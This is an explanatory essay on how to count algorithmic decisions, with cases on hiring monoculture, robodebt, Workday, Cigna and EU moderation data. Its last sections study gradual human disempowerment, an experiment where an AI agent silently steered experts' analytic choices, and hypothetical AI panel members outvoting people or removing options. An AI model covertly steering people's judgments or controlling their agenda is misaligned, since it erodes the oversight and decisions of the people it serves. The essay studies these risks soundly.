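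The correlation could also come from the games rather than the models. An applicant could play them only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the stored results for any application in between. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result would count in their applications to every client for most of a year, even if each client had its own model. A better test would compare the outcomes of people's applications before and after they replayed the games. If the outcomes were much less alike after a replay, the stored results would be the main cause, and pymetrics could have fixed the problem by letting people play again sooner.

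The study covers only one vendor, whose games have little in common with software that reads résumés. It also treats "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is reasonable when a position draws 2,404 applications, but it assumes that employers turned those applicants down.

### Earlier work on shared models

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) formally models this with two firms competing to hire. Each can rank applicants by its own rough method or by a more accurate algorithm available to both. It can make sense for each firm to choose the algorithm, yet the two together can end up with worse hires because they make the same mistakes.

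*Picking on the Same Person* divided the observed rate of total failure by the rate expected from independent decisions, a measure the pymetrics study later adapted. A result of 1 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In its experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models built on the same large general-purpose model, and much depended on how the developers adapted it. A shared component therefore doesn't reliably predict whether two systems will fail together.

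Systems from separate vendors can also make the same errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined three commercial systems each for images, speech and text, using eleven datasets. In every setting, the three systems all failed or all succeeded on the same item more often than expected by chance, partly because some items are harder. But Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a further test on 656 images of skin lesions, in which three models' outcomes overlapped more than expected on darker skin and slightly less than expected on light skin. Two dermatologists who judged the same images showed no such difference. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in large language models to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

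Other researchers dispute that sharing a model shuts more people out. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) simulates 1,000 applicants competing for 500 places at 25 firms. If the firms fill every place, 500 people go without, whether the firms share one assessment or each make their own. Separate assessments give applicants more chances of a lucky high score, but the firms raise their cut-offs to match. Sharing an assessment does affect who misses out, as a single mistake is more likely to exclude a strong applicant. A shared assessment also gives more people their first choice of firm.

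Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use a smaller case to show that sharing an algorithm need not change a person's chance of being rejected everywhere. Three people apply to two firms, which hire one each. If both firms use the same random ranking, a given person comes last, and so gets no job, in two of the six possible rankings, or one in three. If each firm uses its own random ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the person gets no job in 12 of them, also one in three. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. Raghavan had earlier helped to start the worry about monoculture that he now doubts.

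These arguments do not contradict the pymetrics result, because they concern who is hired and the result concerns who is recommended. The number of jobs limits how many people can be hired, but it did not limit how many could be recommended, because pymetrics' threshold was a fixed score of 0.5. The number of people whom no model recommends can therefore grow as models become more alike. The two sides disagree about whether that matters in itself. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher and one of the pymetrics researchers, holds that only people who reach a human reviewer have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season, and that reaching a reviewer does little for someone who then doesn't get the job.

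With the number of jobs fixed, moving from 25 separate assessments to a shared one could change who is out of work without changing the number of deployments, decisions, people assessed or people rejected. Only records that link each person's results across firms would show this change.

### The average system and the average decision

Linked records are rare, but an analyst can learn something about concentration from volumes alone. Leaving out the payment screen, the vendor's model in the invented country handles 600,000 decisions and forty in-house models handle 500 each. The average is 620,000 ÷ 41, or about 15,100 decisions per model, but no model in the country is close to that size.

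The average looks different from the side of the people concerned. Choose a decision at random and ask how many decisions its model handles. The answer is 600,000 about 97% of the time and 500 the rest of the time, which averages about 581,000. With *d* for the number of decisions each model handles, this weighted mean is:

weighted mean = Σ*d*² ÷ Σ*d*

The ordinary mean describes a typical entry in a register, while the weighted mean describes the typical case. They are equal only if every system is the same size. When each deployment is counted separately, the two means are close, at about 1,820 and 1,950, because the hospitals and offices differ much less in size than the models do.

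The pymetrics data show the same effect for people. The average applicant sent 1.24 applications, but an analyst who surveyed applications instead of applicants would find that the average sender had submitted 1.66. Both averages are correct. The second is higher because someone who sent ten applications is counted ten times.

### The effective number of systems

The weighted mean leads to a better answer than 41 to the question of how many models there are. Let *p* be each model's share of all algorithmic decisions. Then:

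effective number = 1 ÷ Σ*p*²

If *n* models are equally used, each share is 1/*n*, the squares add up to 1/*n*, and the effective number is *n*. If one model handles nearly all the decisions, the effective number is close to 1. The sum of squares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. Dividing the total number of decisions by the weighted mean also gives the effective number.

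The invented country's effective number of systems is 1.07 when counted by model. The vendor's share is 0.968, whose square is 0.937, and the forty in-house models add almost nothing to the sum of squares. Counted by deployment, the effective number is 318, a little below the actual 340 because the in-house deployments are small. The country therefore has about one system or about 318, depending on whether models or deployments are counted. The measure gives little weight to the small models, so the gap between the two figures reflects the disagreement about how to count.

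One advantage of the effective number over a raw count is that tiny systems barely change it. If another thousand offices each wrote a small model and used it once a year, the count of models would rise from 41 to 1,041, but the effective number would still round to 1.07.

However, the effective number measures only concentration of use. Ten equally used models from ten vendors have an effective number of ten even if all ten vendors rent the same general-purpose model and fail the same people. Bommasani and colleagues warn that measures of market concentration will not accurately capture total rejection, because one company's models may reject different people, and different companies' models may reject the same people.

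### When deployments are correlated

Statisticians have a separate formula for things that are numerous but alike. Suppose *n* hospitals use a model, and each one's error rate departs from the expected rate by some random amount with variance σ². If the departures are unrelated, the average over all the hospitals has variance σ²/*n*, so the errors of a large group largely cancel out. If any two hospitals' departures have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is instead:

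σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

Setting this equal to the variance for some smaller number of unrelated hospitals, and solving for that number, gives:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 300 hospitals the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent hospitals |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even at a correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, 300 hospitals are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Adding more hospitals barely raises that figure, which is 9.97 for 3,000 hospitals and cannot exceed ten for any number of them.

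An auditor can use this to decide where to look. If the correlation is high, a thorough test of the vendor's model will find most of the errors, and checking more hospitals adds little. If it is close to zero, local thresholds and data matter more than the model, and a clean result at one hospital is almost no evidence about the next. The formula's result of 9.7 reflects how far errors move together and shouldn't be used to set the number of officials who answer for the system. Every hospital needs one because each treats its own patients.

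A vendor also has no single ρ. In the pymetrics data, the results of one person's applications were clearly related, but about nine in ten of the positions tested showed no adverse impact against Black applicants. Some of those positions had too few applicants for the test to detect it. The vendor therefore looks more like one system in a study of repeated rejections than in an audit for racial disparities. Data from Workday's customers may show the same pattern, which would give the judge evidence for both sides.

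### What consolidation does to the counts

Shared models are likely to keep spreading because few decision-makers have the resources to build their own, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). In 2021, more than 30% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used the hiring vendor HireVue, according to *Picking on the Same Person*. Bommasani and colleagues put the figure at over 60% in May 2023. Another company bought the hiring vendor pymetrics in 2022.

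Suppose that the forty institutions with in-house models switch to the vendor's, and nothing else changes:

| Measure, without the payment screen | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models | 41 | 1 |
| Deployments | 340 | 340 |
| Mean decisions per model | 15,122 | 620,000 |
| Effective number by model | 1.07 | 1 |
| Effective number by deployment | 318 | 318 |
| Decision share | 31% | 31% |

Algorithms are involved in the same number of decisions as before, but the mean number of decisions per model grows 41-fold, which readers might mistake for a surge in use. The effective number by model falls only slightly, as it should, because the vendor's model already handled 97% of the decisions.

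A vendor can also raise the count by reorganising its product. If it trained a separate model for each customer, as pymetrics mostly did, instead of selling one model to all of them, the count of models across the 340 deployments would rise from 1 to 340. The effective number by model would rise from 1 to 318, even if the method and most of the training data stayed the same. The change might make errors more local or might make no difference, and finding out would require a test like the one on the pymetrics data. The count in a register that lists repeated products by use case, as the US inventory does with Copilot, would not change.

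Consolidation matters much more when the systems it replaces are large. If ten vendors each handled a tenth of the 620,000 decisions, and one of them bought the other nine and retired their models, the effective number by model would drop from ten to one. A flaw in one model could have reached 62,000 decisions a year before the purchase and could reach all 620,000 after it. The decision share would still be 31%.

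## High-volume screening: should every decision count the same?

A register of systems gives one line each to a fraud screen that checks 50 million payments a year and a pilot that four analysts are trying out. A count of decisions gives the fraud screen too much weight. In the invented country, the payment screen makes 96% of all decisions, so events at the other 600 institutions hardly affect the national figure. If all 300 of the vendor's customers stopped using its model, the decision share would fall only from 97% to 96%.

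### A few marketplaces and everyone else

The EU's database of moderation decisions has the same problem, quite apart from its unreliable labels for automation. Kaushal and colleagues broke down the filings from ten days in November 2023 by platform:

| Kind of platform | Platform | Share of filings |
|---|---|---:|
| Shopping | Google Shopping | 52.2% |
| Shopping | Amazon | 10.8% |
| Shopping | AliExpress | 0.5% |
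| Social media | TikTok | 17.1% |
| Social media | Facebook | 9.8% |
| Social media | Pinterest | 3.8% |
| Social media | YouTube | 1.8% |
| Social media | Instagram | 0.7% |
| Services | Google Maps | 2.6% |
| Various | Seven others together | under 1% |

Google Shopping, Amazon and AliExpress together filed almost two-thirds of the total. Kaushal and colleagues found no tendency for platforms with more users to file more. Applying the formula for the effective number of systems to these shares gives about 3.1, although 16 platforms filed.

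More recent evidence supports this. In late July 2026, the European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page showed 3.24 billion filings over six months. Of the fifty filings on one results page, 31 came from Google Shopping, eight each from AliExpress and TikTok, and three from Pinterest. These fifty entries were next to each other in the results, so they are not a random sample, and AliExpress's eight may have come from a batch that arrived at that moment.

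Maynard's *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* describes building a searchable summary of the whole database. Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, nearly all of them about product listings the marketplace doesn't accept. Maynard therefore warns that "almost any cross-platform sum is really just measuring Google Shopping". The 60 busiest platforms account for about 99.97% of filings, and hundreds of others share the rest. Maynard's estimate of a couple of billion filings a month is too high, since the Commission's count is about 540 million, but Maynard's ranking of platforms agrees with the earlier study.

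How common automated moderation appears depends on whether we count platforms or the statements they file. Kaushal and colleagues name four platforms that reported making most or all of their decisions automatically: AliExpress, Google Maps, Google Shopping and TikTok. These are a quarter of the platforms but filed 72% of the statements. X, LinkedIn and Booking.com, which reported no automated decisions, are 19% of the platforms and filed about 0.04% of the statements.

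Leaving out Google Shopping, the largest filer, doesn't reduce the concentration much. TikTok's share rises to 36% and Amazon's to 23%, and the effective number of platforms rises only from 3.1 to 4.3. A small share can also be a large number of decisions. Platforms gave illegality as the ground for only 0.2% of the filings, but that is still about 260,000 decisions in ten days.

### A hiring funnel

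High volume also distorts the figures within a single institution. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company. An algorithm rejects 900, and recruiters review the other 100 and hire ten.

| Measure | Working | Algorithm's share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hires | 0 ÷ 10 | 0% |
| Final outcomes | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| Rejections | 900 ÷ 990 | 91% |
| Recorded steps | 1,000 ÷ 1,100 | 91% |
| Applicants it processed | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 | 100% |

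The company can truthfully say that people make all of its hiring decisions, even though software made 91% of the rejections, as a rejected applicant's lawyer could truthfully point out. Software made 0% of the decisions to hire, but that figure counts only the final choice. All ten people hired first had to pass the algorithm's screening, so the algorithm was involved, in the broad sense, in 100% of hires.

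The algorithmic share of steps and the algorithmic share of rejections are both 91% by coincidence. If the company replaced its algorithm with three programs that each scored all 1,000 applicants before rejecting the same 900, the share of steps would rise to 97% (3,000 of 3,100), but the share of rejections would stay at 91%. This is a good reason to count outcomes rather than steps.

But the algorithm's share of rejections can also rise without any change in what recruiters do. Suppose a job site makes applying easier and 5,000 people apply. The recruiters still have time for 100 files and still hire ten, so the company tells the algorithm to reject 4,900. The algorithm now makes 98% of all rejections. Each applicant's chance of reaching a recruiter has dropped from one in ten to one in fifty, but the recruiters judge as many people as before.

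### Replacement and addition

Whether the algorithm replaced human decisions or added new ones depends on what the company did before adopting it, which can't be determined from this year's records. If recruiters used to read all 1,000 applications, the algorithm has replaced 900 human decisions. If they read only the first 100 to arrive, it has added 900 decisions, and people still decide as many cases as before.

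A larger example shows how two quite different changes can produce the same share:

| Situation | Decided by people | Decided by software | Software's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| After replacement | 20,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| After addition | 100,000 | 400,000 | 80% |

With replacement, people have lost four-fifths of their decisions. With addition, they have lost none, and the share rises only because the total has grown fivefold. The two can be separated with a simple identity:

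growth in software's decisions = fall in people's decisions + growth in all decisions

The sum is 80,000 + 0 in the replacement row and 0 + 400,000 in the addition row. Most real changes combine replacement and addition. The first term is negative if people make more decisions than before, which can happen when a screen flags so many cases that the office has to hire more reviewers.

The identity needs a count of human decisions from before the software arrived, which few institutions seem to publish. It also leaves out what would have happened without the software. If applications doubled for unrelated reasons and the office bought software instead of hiring staff, the identity would count the extra decisions as additions. One could equally say the software replaced decisions new staff would have made.

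### Robodebt

Addition may sound harmless, since people go on deciding as much as before. But most of the decisions in Australia's robodebt scheme were additions.

Australia's welfare department had compared recipients' declared incomes with tax-office data for years. Compliance officers examined the files with the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* reports that under robodebt, the department removed the officers' investigation and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with pay slips up to seven years old.

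A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Law Society Journal, citing the Commission's report, says the department was sending more than 20,000 automated debt notifications a week in the run-up to Christmas 2016. This roughly matched the department's plan, which according to Information Age was to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as it usually made in a year. Extracts from the Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia add that the department wanted to reduce, and preferably eliminate, human involvement on its side.

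Going from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week is a 52-fold increase, but the two figures may not count the same thing, since the old one counts files that an officer reviewed and the new one counts notifications. BTW Media notes a warning in a Senate report that the name "Robodebt" can blur the differences between the letters that opened a case, the debt notices and the different versions of the scheme. A letter asking someone to explain a discrepancy need not end in a debt, so debts could have increased by much less than 52-fold.

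The weekly figure was also a rate for one busy period. The Australian Government's response to the Commission cites an exhibit that provides a better basis for an annual figure. The exhibit lists 681,292 reviews under one version of the scheme from early 2017. Services Australia, the agency that now runs welfare payments, says the whole programme ended in late 2019. The reviews therefore took place over less than three years and averaged at least 227,000 a year, about eleven times the old number.

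At most 20,000 of those 227,000 can have replaced reviews that officers used to do, so at least 207,000 (91%) were additional. Officers had a part in some of these, since BTW Media reports that staff became more involved in later versions of the scheme, but without it there would have been far fewer reviews of any kind.

The decision share does not reflect any of this. Data-matching software had picked out the old files too, so algorithmic involvement in the broad sense was 100% both before and after robodebt began. The share of reviews that software carried out alone would have risen sharply, but only the total number of reviews would show whether the department had automated its existing 20,000 or was running eleven times as many.

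Counting people gives different figures again. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) says the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from the 381,000 people it pursued, or about A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, presumably including people who never paid anything. Both figures are smaller than the number of reviews under that one version, partly because the department could review the same person more than once and partly because some reviews took no money.

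### Workday's 1.1 billion rejections

The largest number in the Workday lawsuit comes from Workday, which told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period at issue, which began in September 2020. It also said that a notice could reach hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. The court quoted the 1.1 billion figure in its 2025 order and called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join. Workday had a reason to prefer a large number because it was arguing that the case was too big for the court to notify everyone.

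The 1.1 billion figure counts applications rejected "using Workday", a platform that employers can run with the AI features switched off. Reporting it as 1.1 billion algorithmic rejections would assume that the software made or influenced every one. The figure also includes applications from people under 40, who could not join the age claim.

Later figures are much smaller. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday, in its November 2026 filings, says the classes the plaintiffs now propose, which also cover race, sex and disability, would include "millions of applicants". More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them. The filings do not include a count of applicants whom the software rejected.

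The parties dispute whether a person formally made the decisions. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson said that the company's AI tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control. The plaintiffs quote Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". When Judge Lin refused to dismiss part of the case in 2024, she pointed to Mobley's account of rejection emails that came outside business hours and within an hour of his applying, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. She found that these and other allegations made automatic rejection plausible, but no court has yet ruled on whether it happened.

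The order's definition of who can join is also a counting rule. A person qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the application automatically. Lin left open how high a score must be to count as a recommendation. The group is larger if only "strong" scores count than if "good" scores do too.

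The court's rule leaves out applicants whom Workday's software screened only by criteria the employer chose, because the software would then be no different from a spreadsheet. A broad definition of algorithmic involvement would include them. In July 2025 the court also ruled that the group of potential plaintiffs included people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. The ruling probably enlarged that group, though no employer had changed how it hired.

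### Batches of claims and queues of visas

In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or procedures on the claim, and doctors approved the denials in batches. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours.

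The figure counts denied requests rather than patients, some of whom may have had several requests denied. It also leaves out the claims that Cigna paid over the same two months, so it can't be used to calculate a denial rate. Because a doctor formally decided every case, Cigna's total could be zero under a rule that counts only solely automated decisions, while under the broad definition it would be more than 300,000.

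Canada's visa system is different because the software's main output is a place in a queue. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied a system that the immigration department uses to sort temporary visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how staff handle them and how quickly. The natural unit to count is a sorted application. The department says that an officer makes the final decision on each one.

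The department also uses a tool called Chinook to summarize long files for officers. It describes Chinook as based on Microsoft Excel and says the tool isn't AI and makes no decisions. An application that goes through both tools and then to an officer could appear in a log as three steps, two of them algorithmic. Counting only the visa decision gives one outcome, decided by a person with help from two algorithms.

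Canada's official safeguard for such software is the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places each system in one of four impact levels. The assessment treats the triage system as a single unit, however many people are in the queue. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that it did not adequately capture the effects of waiting and delay. A count of visas granted and refused would not capture them either, because it would record the same outcome for an applicant whose visa came in time for a wedding and one whose visa came a month after it.

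The units and the formal decision-makers in these cases are:

| Case | What the main figure counts | Who formally decided |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Notifications or reviews | The department, often with no officer examining the case |
| Workday | Applications rejected on the platform | Employers, according to Workday; the plaintiffs dispute this |
| Cigna | Requests for payment that it denied | A doctor |
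| Canadian visa triage | Applications sorted by risk | An officer, according to the department |

These figures add up to well over a billion, nearly all of it from Workday, but the total is meaningless. Even the three smaller figures shouldn't be added together, because a notification, a denied claim and a place in a queue are different events.

### Three ways to count a screen

There are several ways to stop a mass screen from dominating the total, and the total depends heavily on which one is used. Suppose the invented country's payment screen blocks one payment in a thousand, or 50,000 a year, and lets the rest through.

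| Treatment of payment checks | Working | Decision share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count every check | 50,620,000 ÷ 52,000,000 | 97% |
| Count each account holder once a year | 1,620,000 ÷ 3,000,000 | 54% |
| Count only blocked payments | 670,000 ÷ 2,050,000 | 33% |
| Report checks in a separate total | 620,000 ÷ 2,000,000 | 31% |

Counting each person once per process works well when software scores the same case repeatedly. A borrower whose lender re-scores her every month would add one to the total instead of twelve. This method requires knowing when a process starts and ends, which is easy for a loan application but not for a bank account that stays open for decades. If the statistician treated each month as a new process, and almost every account holder paid for something every month, the 54% would become 90%.

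This method also does little to reduce the count when high volume comes from separate cases. Mobley applied for a different job each time, so his 100 or more rejections would all still count. That is probably right, because each was a separate chance at a job, but it means a platform with a billion applications would still dominate any national total.

Counting only final outcomes excludes scores, flags and other intermediate steps, but it isn't obvious what counts as an outcome for the payment screen. The table counts only blocked payments, but a payment that goes through also settles a customer's request, and on that reading all 50 million payments belong in the total. The table also counts the benefit offices' approvals but not the screen's, so the 33% figure is based on two different counting rules.

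The EU database already counts only restrictions, yet Google Shopping still dominates it. Counting outcomes therefore doesn't prevent one service from dominating the count when outcomes are numerous and easy to produce.

Publishing a separate total for each type of decision is the best of these remedies. If the EU published separate figures for product listings, posts and accounts, a surge in delisted products would no longer obscure a change in account suspensions. Maynard similarly advises choosing one breakdown, and usually one platform, before adding anything up. Since one statement can carry several restrictions, a table of types also needs a rule for those cases, such as counting the decision once under its most serious restriction.

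The obvious drawback is that a government that wants to know whether algorithms make "most" decisions would get a table instead of a single percentage. But neither of the invented country's percentages was right for every kind of decision, since the 97% did not describe benefit claims or hospital care and the 31% did not describe payments.

A more serious objection is that whoever defines the types can influence the result. An agency could put its automated refusals in the same category as millions of routine checks, where nobody would notice them, or split an embarrassing category into ten small ones. Maynard points out that each platform still uses its own content categories in the EU's data, so comparisons across platforms rely on different definitions. A statistical office or regulator should therefore set the types and, when it changes them, publish the old and new versions side by side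 for a year.

For each type, the table could show how many cases people decided alone, how many software decided alone and how many involved both, alongside the previous year's figures. Readers could then see whether software had taken over existing work or added to it. For robodebt, the table would have shown reviews rising from 20,000 to at least 227,000 a year, and readers would have asked why the department suddenly suspected so many more people.

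Another option is to weight decisions by what is at stake, so that losing a benefit counts for more than losing a product listing. This would again produce a single number, but someone would have to make a value judgement about how many delisted products equal one lost benefit.

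## Which count says anything about human influence?

Many people who want a national figure for algorithmic decisions want it as a warning sign. They worry that people could lose control of their institutions gradually, without any single event that would make them object. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to function. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse an order.

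If AI does the work instead of people, institutions need them less, even if everyone keeps the vote. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. One institution can't easily make up for another. For example, a state that taxes AI profits and pays an income to people without jobs gains leverage over them.

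In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs. Economic growth could look healthy in both cases, so the paper proposes other metrics, most of which leave the unit of count open:

| Area | Proposed metric | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
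| Economy | AI's share of GDP | How to divide output between AI and the people using it |
| Economy | Fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | What is major, and what is one decision |
| Economy | Scale of unsupervised AI spending | Whether approving a budget counts as supervising each purchase |
| Culture | Share of widely consumed content created primarily by people or by AI | Whether to count works or views |
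| Culture | Prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI | Whether to count people, accounts or conversations |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation | Whether to measure length, cross-references or readers' understanding |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | Any unit at all |

The choice of what to count can reverse a result. Suppose AI writes 900 articles with ten readers each, and people write 100 articles with 1,000 readers each. AI then accounts for 90% of the articles but only about 8% of the reading.

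A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, has started to gather indicators of this kind. Decision counts can contribute to them, but only for deliberate influence. If a government drew most of its revenue from AI companies instead of workers, that shift would not appear in any register or decision log. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open the research question of how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

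### The case that delegation adds to power

A sceptic can accept every figure on such a dashboard and still deny that any of them measures a loss of human influence. A minister with a thousand civil servants personally makes a tiny share of the ministry's decisions but has far more influence than a minister with no staff. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that programmers would not necessarily lose power if they all used AI to write all their code, and that many people would see this as AI doing valuable work for them. The post concludes that it is hard to find any measure of adoption that clearly tracks disempowerment.

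Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher who studies the loss of human agency, says that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI. He explains in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American research organisation RAND, that he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

Philosophers distinguish "power to" do something from "power over" somebody. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses this distinction to ask under what conditions humanity loses power when AI gains it. Boudreaux's apps increase his power to do things without obviously reducing anyone else's, so people can become able to do more even as AI does more.

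The sceptic can go further and argue that software in public bodies could give legislators, and the voters who chose them, more influence by applying rules exactly. If a hundred clerks each interpret a benefit rule in their own way, the result reflects their habits as well as the law. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, see the clerks' discretion as one way human judgement keeps a state tied to human needs. The robodebt scheme supports their view, because removing the compliance officers' investigation also removed people who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. But discretion can also let a prejudiced clerk ignore the law, so neither side can treat a fall in the number of decisions clerks make as good or bad in itself.

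Some critics also doubt that people would accept a steady loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. People do intervene, as when Australia abandoned robodebt and held a public inquiry into it.

The comparison with the minister works only if the minister can understand what the staff have done and replace them if necessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that extensive delegation may reduce people's influence if they become more dependent on the systems and lose practical ways to contest or replace them. Two offices may report the same decision share even though one could go back to deciding claims by hand next month and the other's last experienced caseworker has retired.

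Understanding can also decline as output rises. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so they could check the agent's work. The sample is small, but the heaviest delegators would have ranked highest on a count of completed tasks.

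### An experiment on who decides

To settle the dispute, we need a definition of influence that doesn't depend on how much work people do themselves. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes disempowerment as the loss of causal influence over decisions, among other things. For a single case, that suggests asking whether the result would have changed if the person had judged differently, and whether it would have changed if the algorithm had given another answer.

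In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin answered the question about the algorithm with a randomised trial. They gave 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, data from an invented farming cooperative. Each specialist worked with an AI agent and recommended whether the cooperative should expand or stop an advisory service for farms. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the specialists didn't know this.

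The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time, as in a coin flip. In a further exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

An ordinary log of this work would list 50 reports, each by a human expert who made every choice. Asking the experts would not have corrected the log. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, although 77% repeated its arguments.

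Other research suggests that self-reports are unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found chatbots writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users seemed to follow word for word. According to Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, users tend to rate potentially disempowering exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly once they appear to have acted on them. A survey's result could therefore depend on whether people answered it before or after the consequences.

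Some of the trial's results also support the sceptic. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. A cooperative would probably prefer the sounder analysis, even if a coin flip had settled the finer points.

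The 86% may overstate the agent's power in ordinary work. Both options were defensible, so the experts had little reason not to agree with the agent, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion more often. A direct test of the agent's lean on the final recommendation estimated an effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate still make the decisions that matter. The trial is good evidence against taking that assumption for granted.

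### Counting who has to agree

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures influence by whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how a group turns its members' preferences into a joint choice. In that theory, a coalition is decisive if the group chooses option X over option Y whenever all the coalition's members prefer X, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

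Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, including how many members are human. They also describe three ways people can lose influence. People can leave decision-making roles, AI systems can gain decision-making power, or AI can control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide.

Take a panel of five people that hears benefit appeals and decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a case, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the panel has ten minimal coalitions. These are the figures for some other panels, again under majority rule:

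| Panel | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people | Coalitions with only AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Removing two of the five people from the panel still leaves every decision with humans. If AI systems take the two empty seats, the minimal coalitions return to their original number and size, but nine of the ten now include an AI system. The three remaining people can still outvote the AI systems if they all agree, but not once a third AI system replaces one of them.

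The table assumes that each AI system votes separately. If all three run on the same vendor's model and always vote alike, they win every vote and are the panel's only minimal coalition. Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of the loss of agency as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. This panel would be in that state even though two people still attend, vote and perhaps sign the rulings.

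The end state needs to be read together with the other metrics. A panel of five people that can act only by unanimous vote also has a single minimal coalition, containing all five, even though its members haven't lost their influence to AI.

Coalition size can also show whether power is becoming more concentrated. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks that a few people or misaligned AI gaining power is more likely than humanity being disempowered altogether. If a government used AI to replace the five-person panel with one loyal official, the coalition would still be entirely human, but its size would fall from three to one.

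Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose the panel may grant an appeal in full, grant it in part, refuse it or ask for more evidence, but software removes "grant in full" before the five people see the file. An analyst who looks only at the remaining options would still find ten all-human coalitions, even though all five people together could not have granted the appeal in full.

Using the model requires data that few institutions collect. An analyst needs the voting rule, a list of members that distinguishes people from AI systems, and enough past votes to show which members always vote together. For agenda control, the analyst also needs a record of the options that software removed. The analyst has to collect all of this repeatedly, because Moon and Boudreaux are interested in the trend.

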